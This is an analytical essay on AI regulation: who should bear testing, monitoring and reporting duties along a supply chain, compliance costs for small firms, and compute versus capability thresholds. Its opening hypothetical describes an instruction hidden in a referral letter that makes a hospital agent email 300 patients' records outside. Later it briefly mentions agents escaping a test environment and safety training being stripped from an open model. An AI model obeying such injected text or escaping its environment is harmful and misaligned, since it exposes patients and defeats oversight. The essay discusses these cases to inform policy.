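Suppose a 40-person firm builds an agent on another company's model and sells it to a hospital. The agent reads referral letters, looks up patient records, books appointments and sends emails. The firm reaches the model through a cloud host. Here is how three kinds of rule might divide the work:

| Duty | Developer-only rule | System-level rule | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
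| testing | the developer tests the model; nobody has to test the agent | the firm tests the agent with its real tools and permissions | the developer tests the model and hands over the results; the firm tests what it added; the hospital runs a supervised trial |
| monitoring | the developer watches for misuse of its model | the firm watches what the agent does | the developer looks for patterns across customers, the firm logs actions, and the hospital checks outcomes |
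| reporting | the developer reports incidents it learns about | the firm reports incidents involving the agent | the firm files the report, and the others must tell it what they know |

Now suppose somebody hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the agent emails 300 patients' records to an outside address. The hospital has the letter and the email, but can't tell whether the model or the firm's software was at fault. The firm has a log of the agent's actions, but doesn't know whether the developer changed the model last week or has seen the same trick elsewhere. The developer may have seen the trick a dozen times without knowing that this agent can email strangers. The host sees only an account making a normal number of requests.

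Under the developer-only rule, nobody had to check the agent's email permissions, and the developer may never learn of the leak. Under the system-level rule, the firm would have tested the agent with its real permissions and probably caught the problem. But the firm would have to test without knowing how the model was trained or how it fails for other customers, and a good test might take specialists a week or two. That is a lot of work for a firm of 40 people, especially if they must repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

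The shared rule looks best in this example. To keep it affordable, Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for certain uses. An integrator would then only have to show that its product stays within those limits. However, each party may assume another is checking, so the rule should name one company to file the report and require the developer to warn the firm about known failures and coming updates.

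### What legislators have chosen

Frontier laws mostly put the duties on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and voluntary frameworks as they stood in June 2026. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill put duties only on frontier developers. The Illinois law and a Michigan bill also put duties on outside evaluators. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover the companies that provide the models, with light transparency duties for those that fine-tune them. The hospital would have no duties under any of these.

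Only SB 1047 would have placed duties on cloud hosts. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to know which customers were using them to train models. According to CSIS, even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties on compute providers. SB 1047's requirement might have exposed a developer training a large model in secret, but it would have done little for the hospital, whose host only runs a finished model.

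The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems come closer to a shared approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. The amendments of summer 2026 also give a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one much of what the 40-person firm lacks. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

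The original provider has no such duty to help, however, if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A developer could include that restriction in its terms and still sell to companies that serve hospitals. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system can still count as high-risk despite a disclaimer if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would invalidate a disclaimer of the duty to help.

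The EU rules also barely cover companies that make tools for agents, such as the hospital's booking software, because these companies provide neither the model nor the system. The Act mostly leaves their duties to contracts, for which the EU's AI Office may write voluntary template terms.

American state laws on discrimination by AI have defined "developer" more broadly than the frontier laws do. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* notes that Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, and similar bills treated anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system as a developer.

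Williams and colleagues recommend first requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by checking who their customers are, limiting fine-tuning or leaving a larger safety margin. A company that modifies the model would face its own duties only if its changes could raise the risk to an unacceptable level and the extra duties would meaningfully reduce it. This would probably spare a firm whose agent books appointments, but the law would need an easy way to tell that firm from one selling a dangerous hacking tool.

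### What compliance costs small firms

No American state has a system-level frontier rule in force, so the available figures on compliance costs come from related fields, and most are forecasts. The most detailed ones cover California's privacy rules. Economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University, who prepared them for the state, estimated that a business would need 120 hours for its first year of risk assessments, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Letting consumers opt out of automated decisions would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. Later years would cost 15–30% as much. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines these estimates critically.

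For the 40-person firm, the two together would cost at most about $40,000 in the first year, or $1,000 per employee. Rinehart thinks this is too low, partly because small businesses often have to hire outsiders. At a consultant's rate of $148 an hour, the risk assessment alone would cost $17,760. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Two gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the assessment, but these are also guesses.

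ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology firms, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. On a $1 million project, that would be about $172,000, several times the Californian figure.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports that PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per deployment before it went out of business. This shows how badly a small company can misjudge the cost, but a firm that puts vehicles on roads has more rules to satisfy than one that sells an office agent.

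Forecasts for the whole economy are less useful. The Common Sense Institute projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 because of its law. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports the Chamber's estimate that the country could lose 92,000 jobs if the law's requirements applied nationwide. Colorado has less than 2% of the American population, so it could hardly account for nearly half of the national loss. Either the two studies measure different things or at least one is far off.

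### From a few developers to thousands of users

Two of the official estimates that Rinehart collected show how total compliance hours grow when duties move from developers to businesses further down the chain. The Commerce Department expected its proposed quarterly reports from frontier developers to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. California's economists counted 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. If all of them needed a 120-hour assessment, the first year would take 6.3 million hours, more than a thousand times as many. The duties are different, and industry groups said the federal figure was far too low, but even if it were ten times higher, the California total would be more than 100 times as large.

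Duties on every AI product could create a similar burden. Williams and colleagues report that by late 2023 more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models. Much of these organisations' testing would repeat the same work on the same models. If the developer prepared a standard set of test results for $1 million and charged 18,000 customers equally, each would pay about $56. Customers would still have to test their own tools and permissions, but a rule that let them rely on the shared results could save them a large part of the cost.

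Contracts can also shift the cost, though not always to the party best able to bear it. The hospital could require the firm to test the agent and pay for any losses. The firm would want the same promises from the developer, but a company of 40 people is unlikely to get a large developer to change its standard terms. Williams and colleagues note that developers already disclaim liability for changes their customers make. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some American software providers have pushed responsibility for risk onto end users who had little practical control over it.

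A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't stop an injured patient from suing someone else in the supply chain. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such suits easier by holding manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable, so the patient need not prove negligence. The firm's promise to cover the hospital's losses is also worth no more than the firm's assets and insurance.

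*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes a stronger remedy. Developers and deployers of systems that keep changing in use would be jointly responsible for correcting unlawful results quickly, and developers could not shift that duty to others by contract. Developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about what went into the system. This seems a good way to get them to share information, because the deployer's lack of bargaining power would matter much less.

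### Regulating the company as a whole

The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour would apply to whole companies rather than individual products. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim to produce models that learn from broad data, handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, and adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on compute.

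The FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers has the same $1 billion threshold but applies it to spending over 36 months. A company that spends $400 million a year for three years would meet that threshold but not Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

A covered company's duties would extend to all its activities that affect frontier risk, including some not tied to a particular model. Such risks include a foreign government stealing an unpublished training method to build its own powerful model, an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, and managers quietly abolishing an internal check. Duties this broad could also have covered the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

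Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the regime should be. In the mildest version, companies would disclose their riskiest activities. A middle version might add a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear power regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

Their reporting scheme would not need a definition of "new model". A company would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between those dates, it would report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Someone would still have to judge which decisions are major, but a company could no longer avoid a report by calling its new product an update.

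They compare this with bank regulation, where requirements often vary with a bank's size. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous, so supervisors watch the whole institution. By contrast, a manufacturer's conduct rarely makes a medicine riskier once it has shipped. A model that a company runs on its own servers is more like the bank's product, since the company can change the model, its tools or its safeguards at any time.

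Such a regime would also need trained inspectors, which bank regulators have. But as SmarterX observes, AI companies pay enormous sums to the people who could audit them. A regulator might find enough auditors to supervise five or ten firms, but it could not find enough for thousands of integrators.

### Small firms, split spending and open weights

A small company with a dangerous system would escape a spending trigger. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same criticism of the California and New York laws, which concentrate on large developers and may miss capable agents from smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this gap could become serious if dangerous abilities spread to systems well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good solution. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had such systems, a second set of company rules might cover them. Otherwise, they expect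 society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

A lower threshold would cover more of these firms. The Michigan bill that CSIS describes applies to developers that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on all their models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, a capable model with a reported cost of about $6 million. But even the $100 million threshold would exclude the 40-person firm and nearly every company like it.

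A large company might also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This is convincing for subsidiaries but doesn't help with independent companies. If one spends $700 million training a model and another spends $600 million turning it into an agent, neither is covered, although together they spent $1.3 billion on the system.

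Open weights create a different problem because the developer loses control of every downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose publishing the weights of frontier models for this reason. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of compute. The developer's original safety tests are therefore weak evidence of how modified versions behave.

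Company-wide duties can still require the developer, before it publishes the weights, to test how easily outsiders could remove the safeguards. After publication, responsibility has to move to whoever modifies, hosts or uses the model. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes putting liability first on a deployer that adapts an open model for a specific purpose. That could work for the hospital's supplier, which has customers and a registered address, but not for an anonymous person running a modified copy on private hardware.

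## How much legal certainty would be lost, and can it be restored?

The 40-person firm behind the hospital's agent could find out in an afternoon whether it had trained a model with 10^26 operations or earned $500 million last year. Finding out whether the agent has a dangerous capability might take weeks of testing, and a regulator could still disagree with the result. This difference is probably the best practical argument for compute thresholds, but good drafting can remove much of it, and compute thresholds are less certain than their defenders usually assume.

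### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a fixed limit, such as 65 miles an hour, a rule. A ban on driving dangerously is a standard, because somebody has to judge each case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyses when each is more economical. A rule usually takes more effort to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. A standard usually takes more effort to apply, because each person has to guess what it requires and a court or regulator then has to decide whether the guess was right. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out how it applies to their plans.

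Whether a detailed rule or a standard costs less therefore depends heavily on how many companies must follow it. Suppose a rule costs a regulator $5 million to write and each company $10,000 to apply, while a standard costs nothing to write but requires each company to spend $300,000 on legal and technical advice. For ten companies, the rule costs $5.1 million in total and the standard $3 million. For a thousand companies, the rule costs $15 million and the standard $300 million.

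By this reasoning, vague wording is tolerable for the few frontier developers, who can afford legal advice and talk to the regulator directly, but not for thousands of integrators and deployers. Legislators have sometimes done the reverse. Texas's HB 1709 would have left businesses to judge whether a system had a "material impact" on someone's access to a job, while the frontier laws give the largest AI companies a numerical compute threshold. That threshold also lets everyone else ignore the law. Under a capability trigger, other companies would lose that assurance unless they had a cheap way to check whether they were exempt.

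Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. A capability trigger can therefore be a rule, though a complicated one. The phrase in Executive Order 14110 about "substantially" lowering the barrier to making a weapon is a standard, but a published list of tests with a pass mark, a token budget and a choice of scaffolds is a rule. Harm definitions usually combine the two. SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is exact, but somebody still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

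### Who bears the cost of doubt

A company that can't tell whether a law covers it may comply unnecessarily, or break the law by accident and be punished. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this uncertainty also harms the public, through weaker protection and more litigation.

When a company is unsure whether a law covers it, its decision to comply depends partly on the penalty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover thinks there is a 10% chance that it is covered. If it ignored the law, its expected fine would be up to €30 million in Europe, but no more than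 $100,000 for a single violation in California. If compliance costs $2 million, a company that cared only about fines would comply in Europe and ignore the law in California.

The penalty section in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer has duties but faces no fine under that section, so it has even less reason to be cautious when it is unsure whether the law covers it.

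A company can also delay a release, most likely when an official might object and nobody outside the government knows the test, as with GPT-5.6 in June. Delay probably hurts a start-up with one product more than a large developer with several. Under harm-based rules, the doubt can instead last for years after release. A developer has to decide now whether a risk is material, but may not learn whether the Attorney General agrees until something goes wrong.

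Under a compute threshold, legal doubt is mostly confined to models near the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accept that how to count compute is unsettled, but note that companies' totals often differ by a factor of ten or more, so most will know whether they are covered. That is true for a firm that has used 10^23 operations, but less helpful to a developer planning a run just below a threshold of 10^26. Companies with a reason to avoid the law would want to plan runs of that size.

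### What counts as training compute?

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a compute threshold leaves open. One is whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data. Training runs also often fail partway and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work twice. The regulator must also decide whether to count computation spent on an experimental training technique that achieves nothing.

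The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer many of these questions. Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100. Providers can leave out compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments in generating data, training a teacher model for distillation, and training reward models.

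SB 53 clearly includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention most of the other items. The table shows how both texts apply to a hypothetical model.

| Computation | Operations | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| completed pre-training run | 8.0 × 10^25 | count | count |
| reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^25 | count | count |
| private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.4 × 10^25 | count | unclear |
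| steps lost when training crashed | 0.6 × 10^25 | probably leave out | unclear |
| training of a larger teacher model | 30 × 10^25 | leave out | unclear |

The two items that SB 53 clearly includes come to 8.9 × 10^25, below the state threshold. The European method gives 1.03 × 10^26, above it. Adding the lost steps gives 1.09 × 10^26, and adding the teacher gives 4.1 × 10^26. The states could also interpret nearly identical wording differently, so the same model could be covered in New York but not in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies would exploit these questions to stay just under the line and that regulators would respond with audits, which would burden both without improving safety.

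Even the European method is approximate, because the European Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, 30% is only about two months of growth, so the margin does little to undermine the threshold's purpose. But it gives a company near the threshold some room to choose an estimate that falls below it.

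Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while people use it, would cause more trouble. For some large language models, the Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A 100-billion-parameter model that learned from 10 trillion tokens of use a month would therefore add 6 × 10^24 operations each month. Starting from zero, it would pass the EU's threshold in under two months and the American one in about 17, whether or not it had become more capable. Ignoring learning after release would be simpler, but a developer could then delay much of its training until after release.

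Automated research could also make it unclear whether a model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient architecture, which the developer uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators could treat the successor as covered because of its origin, but they would then have to decide how much of the discovery was the model's own and how many generations of successors the rule should cover.

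### Fine-tuning a model with an unknown past

A company that adapts an open model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open Qwen models. California's SB 53 seems to require a developer to add its fine-tuning compute to the original model's. Alibaba did not disclose the original compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure whether fine-tuning Qwen for customer service would make Airbnb a large frontier developer. But if the original compute didn't count, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models with little oversight.

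The uncertainty is smaller than this suggests for many open models, because their parameter counts are public. The most heavily trained of the small models in the Commission's examples used 36 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, a model trained on that much data would need about 460 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations, if it used all of them on every token. A company fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model can therefore be fairly confident that the model is far below that threshold, unless the original developer used an enormous amount of compute on reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

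Curl would count the cumulative total but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so the term would cover Google but not Airbnb. This seems sensible, though "substantial" is a standard rather than a precise rule.

The European Commission chose a numerical threshold instead. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model already in the systemic-risk class. Almost anyone can apply this test, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a company could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few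 modifications may currently qualify.

### A threshold that went out of date

A clear numerical threshold can become outdated, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to qualify. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

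Officials could fix the first problem by raising the threshold, but not the second. A training compute threshold for AI may face the same two problems. If the only change is that computing gets cheaper, legislators can raise the threshold to keep pace with frontier models. If developers improve capabilities by other means, such as inference compute or better tools, changing the threshold will not help much. The supercomputer controls mostly became too broad before they failed, whereas an AI compute threshold can cover obsolete models and miss efficient new ones at the same time.

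### Changing a definition in American law

The Reason Foundation says algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using half as many after 16 months and a quarter as many after 32. A legislature that writes a compute threshold into a statute has to pass another statute to change it. An agency can usually act faster and has more technical expertise, but its rule is easier to challenge in court.

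A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final version and wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that the whole process takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. A revision that took 16 months would be about one efficiency doubling out of date when it took effect. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

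The Supreme Court made agency definitions less secure in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Before that, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which definition fits the statute better, and the department would win only if its reasoning was persuasive.

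An agency could face the same argument over "frontier model". Suppose Congress adopted SB 1047's May 2024 test, which covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The agency might want to publish each year how much compute was now needed for that performance. Companies would welcome the clarity, but one whose model fell just above the new figure could argue that Congress had never authorised the agency to set it. Congress can avoid most of this risk by explicitly giving the agency power to define the term.

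Even an explicit power to update the rules may be too narrow. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in a 2022 case about power-plant emissions, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. An agency that had regulated by compute for ten years and then switched to a capability test might lose in court on this ground, even if its statute told it to update the "technical conditions" regularly. Congress should state that the agency may replace compute with a different measure, as well as change the compute figure. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise that figure by regulation would probably survive a challenge, but it doesn't extend to a different measure.

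These doctrines limit federal agencies, while in California a new threshold would require a new law. Curl writes that the state's Department of Technology can update the definition of a frontier model, but the California Legislature's text only allows the department to recommend a change.

### Publishing the tests

A regulator could remove much of the doubt about a capability trigger by publishing the tests, the conditions for running them and the score that triggers the rules. It would also have to specify whether the rules apply to systems that score close to that threshold, since random error can put them on either side. The EU already has a legal basis for something similar, because the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to the EU's compute presumption by delegated act.

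Publishing the tests makes them easier to game. Critics of the classified NSA threshold propose publishing only the kinds of task and keeping the questions secret, which would preserve most of the legal certainty. A list of tests also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so a model with an unexpected dangerous skill could pass every test.

Regulators could use a different kind of list, like the one in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of known substances, and companies need clearance to make anything that isn't on it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers a similar distinction between familiar and unfamiliar models. A developer could look up whether its model belonged to a type that regulators already understood. Such a list would work well for old models, but familiar models can also be dangerous, and someone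 would still have to decide how different a new model must be to count as unfamiliar.

### Letting companies rebut a presumption

The European Commission's guidelines set out a procedure for a company that thinks the compute presumption is wrong for its model. The company should estimate its compute before the main pre-training run begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can submit its objections with the notice.

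The company has to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can use benchmark results or, if training isn't complete, forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission considers this evidence along with how far the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't count, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to manage. Under this approach, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been classified the same way.

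If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, the company can see the draft decision and its file, and can respond. The Commission must give reasons either way. This is much better than the American process in June, when Anthropic received a letter without specific details. But the company must meet all the duties of the systemic-risk class while it waits, and the guidelines set no deadline for an answer. A company near the threshold can therefore try to leave the class, but it can't know in advance whether it will succeed.

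A rebuttable presumption is more accurate than a fixed threshold, because officials can exempt a harmless model. It is also easier to manipulate, since the company supplies most of the evidence and benefits from a low score. The Commission can reverse its decision to accept a rebuttal if the information was misleading or substantially incomplete, or if the facts change. It can also designate the model later on other grounds. These powers discourage cheating, but they also mean that an honest company can rely less on an acceptance.

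The presumption does not help a developer whose model is below the compute threshold but who fears designation. If the Commission designates the model, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### Advance rulings and safe harbours

An advance ruling would let a company describe its plans and get a binding answer before it spends the money. The Commission's guidelines don't provide this. They explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act and invite providers to contact its AI Office, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

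Advance rulings would work well for questions about how to count training compute. If one developer asked whether restarted runs count, the regulator could publish the answer without naming the company, and other developers could rely on it. Rulings on capability would be harder because the model wouldn't exist yet. The regulator could promise only that a model with certain test results would be exempt, and the company would still have to train the model to learn whether it qualified. A company might also describe its plan selectively, so a ruling should lapse if the finished model differs materially from the description. Answering quickly would take skilled staff, but the Commission's evaluation unit is small.

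A safe harbour would protect a company that tested properly and got the wrong answer. SB 53 has a small one, which exempts honest statements that the developer had reasonable grounds to make from its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The European Commission offers another kind by letting providers demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice, though they lose this benefit for any chapter they opt out of.

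Good faith is too weak a condition for a capability trigger. A developer could sincerely trust a test that uses a small token budget and a basic scaffold, even if it misses most of what the model can do. Requiring "reasonable" testing helps less than it seems to. Courts often judge reasonableness by what the industry already does, which gives companies little incentive to do better, as Curl observes of a different California law on chatbots and minors. There are so few frontier developers that their own testing practices could become the legal standard.

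A safe harbour should therefore require a minimum budget, several scaffolds and records that an outsider can check. It should protect the company only from penalties for the period before it discovered the mistake. Once anyone shows that the model has the dangerous capability, the duties should apply. The public would still be exposed until then, but a careful company would not have to fear a fine for an honest error.

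### Grace periods

A grace period gives companies time to prepare. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model, and applies the later deadline throughout the model's life. A company that released a model in July 2025 could apparently add reasoning training in 2026, greatly increase the model's capability, and still have until August 2027 to comply. This rule makes it easy to tell which deadline applies, but it gives companies a reason to build on an old base model.

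Delaying an unclear law also does nothing to clarify it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules on this ground, calling the changes more cosmetic than real. A short grace period after a company first crosses a threshold is easier to defend, especially for a capability trigger, since a developer may not know the result until training is over. The grace period should cover paperwork and audits but not basic safeguards, because letting a company postpone those on a model that has just shown a dangerous capability would defeat the purpose of the trigger.

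### Scheduled revision

Regular reviews can keep a definition accurate, but each one makes the law less predictable. Arnold and Bernardo identify three common worries: that changes will surprise companies, that an agency will stretch the law beyond its purpose, and that the agency will lack the necessary expertise. They recommend fixed review dates, a named and properly funded body to make the changes, and a purpose clause, which might limit future definitions to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially increase a particular risk.

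A legislature could go further and limit each revision. For example, it might let an agency move the compute threshold once a year, up or down, by no more than a factor of three, and add a capability test if compute no longer identified the most dangerous models. Companies could then plan for the worst case, and a court would have less reason to doubt that the legislature had authorised the change. These limits would slow the agency's response to a sudden breakthrough, so it would also need an emergency procedure.

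Developers can also game fixed dates. A developer that expected a lower threshold in January could hurry to release its model in December. To prevent this, the new definition should also apply to models already on the market, after a few months' notice.
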